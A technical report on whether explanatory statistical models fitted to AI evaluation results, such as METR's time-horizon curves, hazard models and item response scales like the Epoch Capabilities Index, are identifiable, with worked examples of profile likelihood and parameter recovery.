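# Identifiability of explanatory models fitted to AI evaluation results

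## What a fitted explanation claims, and when data can support it

A parameter of a statistical model is identifiable from a given kind of data if enough of that data would leave only one possible value for it. If several values would match any such data equally well, the parameter is non-identifiable, and more data of the same kind will not show which value is right. The idea has long been used in econometrics and systems biology. It matters for AI evaluation because analysts now fit small models to evaluation results and draw explanations from the fitted numbers. They conclude, for example, that an AI agent (a language model with tools, working through a task on its own) fails at a constant rate per minute of work, that one general ability lies behind the scores on many different tests, or that capability grows exponentially. Any of these explanations may be true, but if a rival fits the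 same results equally well, the results give no reason to prefer the published one.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses "model" only for the statistical object, because the word also commonly means a language model. This report does the same, and uses "AI system" for the thing under evaluation.

### The data and METR's success curve

Evaluation results begin as a table in which each row records one run, meaning one AI system's attempt at one task, and the evaluator scores it as a success or a failure. The row also includes facts about the task, such as its length and the family of similar tasks it belongs to, and facts about the system, such as its release date. Evaluators usually run each system on the same task several times because an AI system's behaviour is partly random. However, eight runs of one task, or of near-copies from one family,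 provide less information than single runs of eight unrelated tasks.

The best-known data of this sort come from METR, a research non-profit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on software tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's human time. One short task, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. One of the hard tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. The original suite had 170 tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026) expanded it to 228, which fall into about 80 families. An AI system typically gets about eight runs at each task, and Nguyen and Fithian use results from 26 systems.

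For 29% of the 228 tasks, by Nguyen and Fithian's count, METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's estimate instead. These estimates are most common among the longest tasks, the range the strongest AI systems have now reached. METR had measured times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A further METR update from November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The published disputes over explanation, though, concern the suites of 170 and 228 tasks.

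To each AI system METR fits a success curve, which gives the probability of success p on a task of human time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, t/h is one, so p is one half for any value of b. The slope b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 60 minutes and b at 1, the curve gives a success probability of 80% at 15 minutes and 20% at four hours. In general, the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when b is 1 and a sixteenth when b is 0.5. Statisticians call the curve logistic because the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)), equal b(ln h − ln t), which is a straight line in the logarithm of human time.

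This fit does not use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian stress. METR then plots the resulting horizons against release dates and fits them with a second model, the familiar exponential trend.

### Summary, prediction and explanation

An analyst can use such a curve for several purposes, the least demanding of which is to summarize results. METR summarized many hundreds of runs in one number when it gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That number is sound as long as the curve fits the results closely where the success rate is near 50%.

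To support prediction, the curve must also give the right probability for tasks that the AI system has not yet attempted, or be accurate at a success rate, such as 99%, that the suite is too small to measure directly. An analyst can check some predictions by fitting the model to part of the data and scoring it on the rest (a held-out score).

An explanation is a claim about why the results came out as they did. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed, based on METR's results, that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope. Ord tentatively suggested that this would mean long tasks consist of many subtasks, failing any one of them fails the whole task, and agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. A developer who believed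 this would work on error recovery. A summary or a prediction alone would not give the developer a reason to do so, and two models can match on every summary and prediction within the suite while supporting opposite choices about what to work on.

### Likelihood and identifiability

Fitting a model usually means finding the parameter values with the highest likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results if those values were the true ones. Suppose an AI system succeeds in six of eight independent runs of a task. If its chance of success is p, the probability of that particular sequence of outcomes is p^6 × (1−p)^2, which is 0.0111 at p = 0.75 and 0.0039 at p = 0.5. The best fit is 0.75, but its likelihood is only about three times that of 0.5, so eight runs cannot exclude 0.5. METR's procedure fits whole curves in the same way. It multiplies such terms over all tasks, gives less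 weight to tasks from large families, and searches for the h and b that make the product largest.

The search always returns something, whether or not the data can determine it. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two senses of identifiability. A parameter is structurally identifiable if all settings of the model that produce the same output give it the same value, so that unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. It is practically identifiable if the available data narrow its value enough. Structural identifiability is necessary for practical identifiability but does not guarantee it. A better optimiser will not fix a structural failure. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026), a guide to software for differential equations, lists among common mistakes the belief that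 such a failure is a numerical or software fault.

Wieland and colleagues call a parameter identifiable if its confidence interval is finite, which is a low bar for evaluation work. On the old suite, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an AI system from Anthropic, was 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268. That interval meets the requirement even though it spans a factor of more than eleven. On the larger suite, METR reports an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The model had not changed, and the interval narrowed mostly because the larger suite had more long tasks. A more useful standard is that the interval be narrow enough for the question the analyst wants to answer.

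Two models are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of the observed data, though they may give quite different accounts of how the data arose. Any possible data set of that kind has the same probability under both models, so no measure of fit, likelihood or held-out score computed from such data can distinguish them.

### Three ways in which an explanation can fail to be unique

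Parameters can trade off against each other within one model. Suppose an AI system has a half-life of 60 minutes and works in steps, each with the same independent chance of a fatal error. If it takes one step per minute of human time, it has a 50% chance of surviving 60 steps, so each step fails with probability 1 − 0.5^(1/60), or 1.15%. If it takes ten steps per minute, it has the same chance of surviving 600 steps, so each fails with probability 1 − 0.5^(1/600), or about 0.12%. If it takes one step every ten minutes, the error rate is 10.9% per step. All three combinations of step rate and error rate give the same chance of success at every task length.

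If a system takes r steps per minute and each step has error probability e, it succeeds on a task of length t minutes with probability (1−e)^(rt). The results determine only the quantity −r × ln(1−e), which for small errors is approximately r × e, here about 0.0116 per minute. Statisticians call this an identifiable combination, the term used in *Determining Structurally Identifiable Parameter Combinations Using Subset Profiling* (2013). More runs would give a more precise estimate of the product but would not separate r from e. Other data, such as a log of the system's actions, could separate them if analysts could agree on what counts as a step. Ord presents it as a feature of the constant-rate model that its predictions don't depend on how a task is divided, so that one 60-minute task gets the same answer as six 10-minute ones. For the same reason, fitting the model cannot show how reliable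 a single step is.

A different failure arises when two curves are too close together for the available runs to distinguish them. An exponential curve with a 60-minute half-life and METR's curve with h = 60 and b = 1 both give a 50% success rate at one hour. They give 84% and 80% respectively at 15 minutes, and 6% and 20% at four hours. The models are not equivalent, and enough four-hour tasks would decide between them, but this may take many tasks because those that take humans the same time differ widely in how hard AI systems find them.

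In the third case, analysts may know the curve perfectly and still not know what produced it. Suppose that each task has a constant hazard, the rate of failure at each point given no failure so far, and that hazards vary across tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. Averaging the success probabilities over the tasks gives exactly 1/(1 + t/h), which is METR's curve with slope 1. Now suppose instead that all tasks of a given length are alike, and that the hazard falls as the work proceeds, as 1/(h + t). With h at 60 minutes, the hazard starts at 1.7% a minute and halves after an hour. The success curve is again exactly 1/(1 + t/h), but here it flattens because the AI system becomes less likely to fail in each minute as it works, whereas in the first example it flattens only because tasks differ.

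Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that, in a family of models where each task's hazard follows a power of time and tasks differ by a multiplying factor, any curve of METR's form with a slope below 1 is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within a task. Zhao plots the case b = 0.8, in which all three give the same curve. The result requires differences between tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports such differences. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao is responding to Ord, who by February 2026 had replaced the constant hazard with one that declines as a task goes on, and argues that the success curve cannot support that reading either.

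### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Nearly every sensible curve fits METR's results reasonably well. Kwa and colleagues call their logistic fit fairly good, apart from a jump between the very short tasks and the rest. Ord judged that an exponential, which has one parameter instead of the logistic's two, did about as well overall. In a METR research note of March 2026, Alexander Barry tried eleven alternatives and scored them on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope for all AI systems scored best, but a survival curve, a local smoother and most of the other logistic variants did similarly well. A METR employee, commenting personally on the forum post *how to game the metr plot*, described the logistic as just one of many functions that fit reasonably.

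The psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued in *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000) that a good fit alone does not show which outcomes a theory rules out, how firmly the data exclude those outcomes, or whether any plausible outcome would have contradicted the theory. Almost everyone would expect success to fall with task length, so predicting the decline lends a model little support. The constant hazard model makes a riskier prediction. It requires the 80% horizon to be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, whereas METR's two-parameter curve can fit any ratio below one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the estimated ratio was 0.25, which Ord judged to be within the margin of error. The data were therefore too noisy to test the prediction stringently, which is the second problem Roberts and Pashler describe.

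John Anderson made a related point about mimicry in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), when psychologists were debating whether people think in images or in sentence-like propositions. He argued that behaviour alone could not settle the question, because a theorist can offset a change in the assumed representation with a matching change in the processes that operate on it. In the hazard example, an assumption about how tasks differ similarly offsets an assumption about what happens inside a task.

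A bad fit still counts against a model. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems, which METR's straight line in log time cannot reproduce. Their version, which adds a bend to the line, had better held-out scores on all twelve of their measures. But analysts go wrong when they treat one model's good fit as proof that no other model fits.

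### When non-uniqueness is harmless

It does no harm for several explanations to fit the data if they all give the same answer to the question at hand. In the example of the steps, every version gives a 12.5% chance of success on a three-hour task, but the error rate of a single action differs a hundredfold between the slowest and the fastest stepping. The same set of fits can therefore be harmless for one question and a serious problem for another. Wieland and colleagues likewise note that in special cases a model can predict precisely although its parameters are not identifiable. Barry's estimates of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 in the METR note include 12 hours from the standard fit and about 7 to 8 hours after correction for noise in the human times. These estimates all put the horizon above one hour, but they differ on whether it exceeds eight.

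Growth rates are a milder case. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous forum post, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole analysis. A systematic error as large as the spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected, because an error that multiplies all human times by the same factor also multiplies all horizons by that factor, without changing their doubling time. An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. For example, if METR's harder tasks went to stronger people, the long human times would be too short relative to the others. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

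## Checking whether the parameters are determined at all

In the half-life example, the formula shows that step rate and error rate affect the success probability only through their product. This problem is harder to spot in a model with hundreds of parameters, which is common when analysts compare many AI systems on many tasks. They can still check for it before collecting any results. They write down how the parameters determine the probability of each possible data set, look for parameter changes that leave all those probabilities the same, and run a matrix test to catch any changes they missed. If such changes are possible, they rule them out by convention and report the convention with the estimates.

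Writing out a model's formula is often enough to check whether its parameters are determined. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2025) starts from a standard model of votes in a legislature. Each bill has a "yes" position, a "no" position and a noise level, and legislators tend to vote for the position closer to their own. But these three numbers affect the probability of a yes vote only through two combinations. A bill with positions 1 and 0 and noise 1 gives the same probabilities as a bill with positions 1.5 and −0.5 and noise 2. With enough votes, we could estimate the midpoint, 0.5, but no number of votes would determine how far apart the two positions are.

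### The matrix test

The economist Thomas Rothenberg described the test in *Identification in Parametric Models* (1971). It uses the information matrix, which measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves around a given setting of the parameters. For independent runs with success probabilities p, the entry for parameters u and v is the sum over all runs of

(∂p/∂u) × (∂p/∂v) / (p(1−p))

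If changing the parameters in some direction leaves every p unchanged, the likelihood is flat in that direction and the matrix's rank (its number of independent rows) is less than the number of parameters. Rothenberg proved that, where the rank is constant across nearby parameter values, the parameters are locally identifiable exactly when the matrix has full rank. A computer can find the rank by counting the nonzero eigenvalues.

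"Locally" means that no equivalent setting lies close by, so the test can miss a distant one. The rank can also drop only at special settings, which is a reason to compute it at several. The matrix must come from the likelihood alone, because a penalty on large values or a Bayesian prior adds curvature where the likelihood is flat. A penalised or Bayesian fit can therefore return a single answer even when the data do not determine one.

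### Shift, scale and sign

An item response model gives each AI system a latent ability θ and each task, or item, a latent difficulty b. The two-parameter version also gives each item a slope a, which determines how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With ability θ = 2, difficulty b = 1 and slope a = 1, the log-odds a(θ − b) are 1 and the success probability is 73%. Ability 12 and difficulty 11 with the same slope also give 73%, as do ability 4, difficulty 2 and slope 0.5. Reversing the signs of the original three values, to −2, −1 and −1, gives 73% again. Making any one of these changes for every system and item leaves all the probabilities the same. The probabilities therefore don't determine the zero point, unit or direction of the ability scale.

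The matrix test detects the first two, the shift and the stretch. At ability 2, difficulty 1 and slope 1, the log-odds change by 1 per unit of ability, −1 per unit of difficulty and 1 per unit of slope. Raising ability and difficulty together by one unit therefore changes the log-odds by 1 − 1 = 0. Stretching the scale changes ability, difficulty and slope in the proportions 2, 1 and −1, which changes the log-odds by 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. With ten systems and fifty items, the model has 110 parameters, so the rank is at most 108. The rank doesn't reflect the reversal of signs, because small changes to the parameters can't produce it.

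These freedoms are harmless once the analyst fixes them. In the one-parameter model, where every slope is 1, only the zero point is undetermined, and requiring the difficulties to sum to zero fixes it. The two-parameter model also needs a fixed unit, for example one slope set to 1, and a rule that slopes are positive on the whole. If each system has several abilities instead of one, the analyst can also rotate the axes.

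Gaps in the results can leave the parameters even less determined. Suppose one group of systems took only coding tests and another group took only mathematics tests. The analyst could then add 5 to every ability and difficulty on the coding side alone without changing the fit, so the results could not show which group is more able. Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, which studies how to score AI systems without an answer key, guards against this by requiring the systems and items to form one connected network, with at least three results for each system and item.

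### Why a guessing rate causes deeper trouble

The three-parameter model adds a guessing rate c to each item, the success probability that remains however low the ability:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

This can allow nonlinear changes to the ability scale, whereas the earlier freedoms allowed only shifting or stretching it. The table gives two sets of parameter values for three systems and two items, with every slope equal to 1.

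| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities of the three systems | −1.39, 0, 1.39 | −0.69, 0.22, 1.45 |
| Difficulties of the two items | 0, 1.39 | −0.29, 1.32 |
| Guessing rates of the two items | 25%, 25% | 0%, 20% |
| Success on the first item | 40%, 62.5%, 85% | 40%, 62.5%, 85% |
| Success on the second item | 29.4%, 40%, 62.5% | 29.4%, 40%, 62.5% |

Setting B comes from adding 0.25 to exp(θ) for every system, subtracting 0.25 from exp(b) for every item, and adjusting the guessing rates to match. The systems are equally spaced in setting A, but in B the upper gap is a third larger than the lower one. Neither more runs nor more items of the same slope would distinguish the two settings. The analyst needs outside knowledge about at least one item, for example that nobody can guess a working 200-line program.

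Psychometricians disagree about how general this problem is. Ernesto San Martín, Jorge González and Francis Tuerlinckx argued in *On the Unidentifiability of the Fixed-Effects 3PL Model* (2015) that the item parameters of the three-parameter model are not identified when each test-taker has a separate ability with no assumed distribution. Hao Wu disputed this in *A Note on the Identifiability of Fixed-Effect 3PL Models* (2016), arguing that under mild conditions only the zero point and unit of the ability scale are undetermined. The algebra supports Wu if the items' slopes differ. When two items have the same slope, 1/(1−p) on one is a linear function of 1/(1−p) on the other. A line supplies only two numbers, which are not enough to determine the two guessing rates and the gap in difficulty. When the slopes differ, the line becomes a curve, and with enough systems at different ability levels,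 its shape determines the guessing rates. But if the slopes are nearly equal, the curve is nearly a line, and an analyst would need a great many runs to tell them apart.

A fourth parameter, which caps even the best systems' chance of success below 100%, adds a second way to bend the scale when slopes are equal. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted this four-parameter model to the results of 12 AI systems on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, so they had at most 12 outcomes from which to estimate each item's four parameters. The extra parameters did not consistently improve predictions of held-out answers. Fitted by maximum likelihood, the models with one, two, three and four parameters per item predicted 72.2%, 71.7%, 72.2% and 72.1% of these answers correctly. When the parameters were estimated with a neural network that Zhou and colleagues designed for the purpose,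 the figures were 79.5%, 75.6%, 79.7% and 80.0%.

Zhou and colleagues chose the four-parameter version and based explanations on it. Their fit gave one four-option psychology question a guessing rate of 75%, and they suggest that such values can indicate contamination, meaning that the answer was in the systems' training data. But an easy item with a shallow slope and no guessing could produce nearly the same 12 outcomes. They also refitted their model to random subsets of the items and took correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 with the original item estimates as a sign that item properties are stable. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fitting procedure can return similar values each time even when other values would fit as well.

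### What a proof of identifiability covers

In *Latency-Response Theory Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that a model using both correct answers and reasoning length is identifiable. In their model, each AI system has a latent ability and a latent speed. Ability affects the chance of a correct answer through a normal curve instead of a logistic one, and speed affects the logarithm of the number of tokens (word fragments) the system writes before answering. Across systems, the two traits follow a joint normal distribution with an unknown correlation.

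Xu and colleagues fix the zero point and unit by giving both traits mean 0 and variance 1. Their theorem then requires that at least three items depend on ability and at least three on speed. It also requires the slopes for each trait to have a positive sum, which fixes the direction of each scale.

The number three comes from factor analysis, which the proof builds on. Suppose one hidden trait explains all the correlation between items. The correlation between two items is then the product of their loadings, which are their correlations with the trait. Two items give only one correlation, which is not enough to determine two loadings, but three items give three correlations for three loadings. If these are 0.48 (items 1 and 2), 0.40 (items 1 and 3) and 0.30 (items 2 and 3), the square of the first loading is 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8, and the other two are 0.6 and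 0.5. Reversing all three signs gives the same correlations, which is why the condition on the sums is needed.

Any maths benchmark with a few dozen questions should easily meet these conditions. The theorem covers the item parameters and the correlation between ability and speed. That correlation was strongly negative on all four benchmarks Xu and colleagues used, meaning that more able systems tended to write longer reasoning. The theorem does not guarantee a precise estimate of any single system's ability. It also assumes that the model is correct, including that abilities are normally distributed and that the systems are independent. Xu and colleagues reached 138 systems by running systems under two prompts and counting each combination separately, so the 138 are probably not independent.

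### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known use of an item response model in AI evaluation is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places AI systems of several years on one scale although no single benchmark spans them all. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Whole benchmarks take the place of items, and the expected score of an AI system with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α is

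score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

They fitted this to 1,324 scores of 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks, with one parameter for each system and two for each benchmark, or 255 in total. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so they fix both by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense sentence puzzles, difficulty 0 and slope 1, which leaves 253 parameters to estimate. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65.

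The published index uses the same equation with a different fit and different anchors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit in which the difficulties sum to zero and the slopes multiply to one, followed by a linear conversion that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores have no uncertainty because they are fixed. In a table from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-5 is at 150.00 without an interval, while Claude Opus 4.5 is at 149.93 with an interval from 146.57 to 152.57. The intervals of the other systems describe their positions relative to the anchors, so GPT-5's missing interval does not mean that Epoch knows its capability more precisely than that of Claude Opus 4.5.

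Readers who compare index values from different dates have to check which systems anchor the scale. In the discussion under the launch announcement, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the system at 150 is GPT-5 with medium reasoning, but in the later table it is GPT-5 with high reasoning. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the calibration points may change again.

#### Claims that survive a change of units

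Any claim that depends on the anchors is a claim about the convention used to set the scale. On the WinoGrande scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which is 46% above the 1.81 of the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the published index, the same two models score 150 and 130, a difference of 15%. Neither percentage is meaningful, because both depend on the anchors. A growth rate also needs its units. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of leading systems rises by 0.55 a year on the WinoGrande scale, which is about 13 points a year on the published index.

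The order of the systems does not change with the anchors, and neither do ratios of differences. Ho and colleagues describe OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, as half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. The exact fraction is 0.56/1.05, or 53%, and any choice of zero point and unit gives the same figure. (The order does depend on which benchmarks enter. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight.)

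*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, measures capability gaps in index points and tests how much its conclusions depend on the index. The signs of two main results stayed the same with a rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis, though that index covered only 10,192 of the 18,574 papers. The numerical cut-off for a large gap could not be reused on the rival index, so *Frontier Lag* set the new cut-off at the same percentile of papers, which was 5.0 points.

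#### Claims that rest on the link function

The link function is the formula that turns the difference between capability and difficulty into an expected score. Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This holds under any choice of anchors, but it depends on the decision to model the expected score as a logistic function of the difference.

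To see this, replace every capability C and difficulty D by X = exp(C) and Y = exp(D). The equation becomes

score = 1 / (1 + (Y/X)^α)

and every predicted score is the same as before. This is METR's success curve, with X in place of the 50% time horizon and Y in place of human time. A steady gain of 0.55 a year in C is exponential growth of 73% a year in X. The benchmark scores fit both descriptions equally well, so they cannot show whether capability "really" grows linearly or exponentially. Even o1-mini's position changes, from 53% of the way between GPT-4 and GPT-5 to 40%. Epoch's claim that progress sped up in 2024 also presupposes a scale, because steady growth in C is accelerating growth in X.

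| Claim | Survives new anchors | Survives the change from C to X |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 | yes | yes |
| o1-mini is 53% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | yes | no |
| Ten points mean the same everywhere on the scale | yes | no |
| Capability grows linearly | yes | no |
| GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | no |

Even if an analyst keeps the difference form as the natural choice, the shape of the link still matters, though here the data have some bearing. Suppose three systems score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark. With a logistic link they are equally spaced, because their log-odds are 0, 1 and 2. With a straight-line link, the first gap is 23 percentage points and the second is 15. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fit about as well as the logistic curve. Its mean squared error was slightly lower (0.0095 against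 0.0098), but the AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, was slightly better for the logistic curve. They did not report the growth trend under the straight line, and a claim of linear growth needs that comparison. The two trends might be similar, because a suitably chosen line stays within two percentage points of the logistic curve between scores of 20% and 80%, and a scale built from many benchmarks relies mostly on that middle range.

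Robertson found a similar near-tie on scores that an AI judge gave to 30 sets of summaries, where a straight-line link had a held-out error of 0.121 and a logistic link 0.123. For a sharper test, Robertson checked additivity directly. If each score is an ability minus a difficulty, the gap between two systems must be the same on every item. The typical violation was 0.129 on the raw scores and 0.438 after a logistic transformation, which Robertson took as evidence for the straight line. Part of that difference arises because the transformation stretches scores by a factor of two near the middle of the range and by more towards the ends, which enlarges the violations. A fair test would compare the violations with the spread of the transformed scores.

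A step on the index's scale has a clearer meaning when the index is tied to a quantity with its own units. Ho and colleagues found that a linear relation between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizons explained 85% of the variance. According to Epoch's FAQ, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index launched. Ten points would then mean a horizon roughly four times as long anywhere on the scale, if the relation holds outside the range in which Epoch measured it.

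## Measuring how tightly the data hold the parameters

If a model passes the matrix test, unlimited data would determine its parameters, at least locally, but a few hundred runs may still leave them very uncertain. An analyst has to measure that uncertainty using the actual results or a simulated data set of the same size.

Suppose an AI system succeeds in 90 of 100 independent runs on five-minute tasks and 85 of 100 on ten-minute tasks, and an analyst fits the model

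p = c × 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the half-life from Ord's constant-hazard model. The ceiling c, which can't exceed 1, is the success rate on tasks of almost no length. A ceiling below 1 allows for failures unrelated to length, such as a misread instruction. Success falls from 90% at five minutes to 85% at ten, which gives a half-life of 61 minutes, and c must then be 0.953 to give 90% at five minutes. The curve passes exactly through both results, but many quite different curves pass almost as close.

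### The profile likelihood

*Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models* (Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, 2009) proposed a way to find these other curves. The analyst fixes one parameter at a value, refits all the others, and records the highest likelihood reached. Repeating this over a range of values gives the parameter's profile likelihood. If the profile is completely flat, the parameter is structurally non-identifiable. If the profile has a single peak but never falls far enough on one side to exclude any value there, the parameter is practically non-identifiable.

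"Far enough" depends on a threshold. The increase in deviance at a parameter value is twice the drop in log-likelihood from the best fit, and in large samples the 95% interval contains every value where this increase is less than 3.84. The table gives the profile for h in the example, with the predictions of each refitted curve.

| Half-life fixed at | Best c | Deviance cost | Success at 7.5 minutes | Success at four hours |
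|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 1 | 4.08 | 82.5% | 0.2% |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 2.18 | 84.1% | 0.4% |
| 40 minutes | 0.991 | 0.30 | 87.0% | 1.5% |
| 61 minutes | 0.953 | 0 | 87.5% | 6% |
| 120 minutes | 0.915 | 0.28 | 87.6% | 23% |
| 240 minutes | 0.895 | 0.64 | 87.6% | 45% |
| Infinite (no decline) | 0.875 | 1.15 | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The cost passes 3.84 just above 27 minutes. In the other direction it never gets there, because even a system whose success doesn't decline at all costs only 1.15. The 95% interval for the half-life therefore runs from about 27 minutes to infinity. (The threshold of 3.84 assumes that the true value is not at the edge of the permitted range. An infinite half-life is at the edge, where the right threshold is 2.71, but 1.15 is below that too.)

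Profiling c instead gives a similar answer. Fixing c at 1, as in Ord's original model, worsens the fit by only 0.4 and gives a half-life of 39 minutes, so the results don't determine whether there is a ceiling below 1. The curves that pass the test predict success rates from about 0.2% to 87.5% at four hours.

*Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* points out that unidentifiability is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp cutoff for how shallow a profile must be. The method also assumes that the model is correct. Under a wrong model, a narrow profile can give a precise estimate of something other than the intended quantity. The method depends on finding the best refit at every step, and an optimiser that gets stuck will make the profile too steep. It also treats every run as independent, so it tends to understate the uncertainty when many runs repeat the same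 task.

### Why standard errors mislead on a flat ridge

Most software reports standard errors computed from the curvature of the log-likelihood at the best fit. This approximates the log-likelihood by a parabola with the same peak and curvature, which is accurate when there is plenty of data. In the example, however, the likelihood has a long ridge along which a longer half-life and a lower ceiling offset each other. The log-likelihood falls slightly along this ridge and then levels off, so a parabola, which keeps falling, approximates it poorly away from the peak.

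The standard error for h is 57 minutes, which gives a 95% interval from −51 to 172 minutes. A negative half-life would mean that success rises with length. An analyst who fits the logarithm of h instead gets an interval from 10 to about 380 minutes, and one who fits the failure rate, which is proportional to 1/h, gets 21 minutes to infinity. All three intervals use the same results and the same best fit, but they differ because a log-likelihood that is a parabola in h isn't one in log h or 1/h. The profile gives the same interval for all three, since the likelihood of a fitted curve doesn't depend on how the analyst writes its parameters.

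The logarithmic version excludes half-lives of seven hours or more, even though they are consistent with the results. It also includes a half-life of 10 minutes, which the results rule out because success could then be no higher than 71% at five minutes and 50% at ten.

Raue and colleagues note that the curvature interval of a structurally identifiable parameter is always finite, so it cannot reveal practical non-identifiability. In their model of a cell signalling pathway, one parameter was the rate at which a protein complex enters the nucleus. The profile gave this rate a lower limit of about 0.07 and no upper limit. The curvature method gave the same lower limit but added an upper limit of about 1.4, which the measurements did not support.

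### What results at 60 minutes would add

The profile also shows where new results would help. Raue and colleagues recommend plotting the predictions of the fits along the profile and taking new measurements where they differ most. At 60 minutes, the curves inside the interval predict between 22% and 87.5%. At 7.5 minutes, all the curves in the table agree to within about five percentage points, so more runs near there would separate them slowly.

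Suppose the analyst adds 100 runs on 60-minute tasks and 48 succeed, as the best fit predicts. The interval for the half-life shrinks to about 44 to 89 minutes, and predicted success at four hours lies between about 2% and 14%. Ten successes in just 20 runs at 60 minutes would be enough to exclude a system with no decline. With only five- and ten-minute tasks, the analyst would need about 235 runs of each length to reach the threshold of 2.71, assuming that the success rates stayed at 90% and 85%.

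A third length also makes it possible to test the exponential shape. Two parameters can match two success rates exactly as long as success falls moderately with length, so the original results could hardly have been evidence against that shape.

### Recovering known parameters

Parameter recovery tests the whole fitting procedure on simulated data. As Wilson and Collins (2019) describe in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, the analyst simulates data with known parameter values, fits the model to those data, and compares the estimates with the known values. The simulated data should have the same design and size as the real data, and the parameter values should cover the range that matters for the real fit. In one example, a model of how people learn from rewards, Wilson and Collins repeated this 1,000 times with different values. Their estimates of the parameter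 that controls how random the simulated choices are were accurate when its true value was between 1 and 10, but less accurate outside that range.

In the half-life example, an analyst would simulate 100 runs at each of the two task lengths, using a half-life of 61 minutes and a ceiling of 0.953, then refit the model, and repeat this many times. In about one simulation in six, the success rate on the ten-minute tasks is at least as high as on the five-minute ones, and the fit returns an infinite half-life. In roughly another quarter, the estimated ceiling is at its limit of 1. Among the other fits, high ceilings go with short half-lives. Wilson and Collins advise looking for such correlations between estimates. If the simulated values were uncorrelated, a correlation between the estimates indicates that the parameters trade off against each other.

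The procedure would also be a useful check on the four-parameter item response model that Zhou and colleagues fitted to 12 AI systems. They could simulate 12 outcomes for an easy item with a shallow slope and no guessing, then count how often the fit returned a guessing rate near 75%.

Wilson and Collins stress that successful recovery is a best case, because the simulated data come from the model being fitted. In their example, simulated choosers slightly prefer one side, and a fitted model that ignores this preference recovers the other parameters much less accurately. Leaving out the ceiling in the half-life example has a similar effect. If the true half-life is 61 minutes and the true ceiling is 0.953, the estimated half-life settles at about 39 minutes, however many runs there are at five and ten minutes. A recovery test that leaves the ceiling out of both the simulation and the fit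 would not detect this error.

### Recovering the right model

An analyst can test the choice between rival models in the same way. Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2004) developed a method for this in *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap*. The analyst fits two models to the real data and generates many artificial data sets from each fitted model. The analyst then fits both models to every artificial data set and records the difference in fit. These differences give the range to expect if one model is true and the range to expect if the other is. Schultheis and Naidu (2014) applied the approach to more than two models in *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method*.

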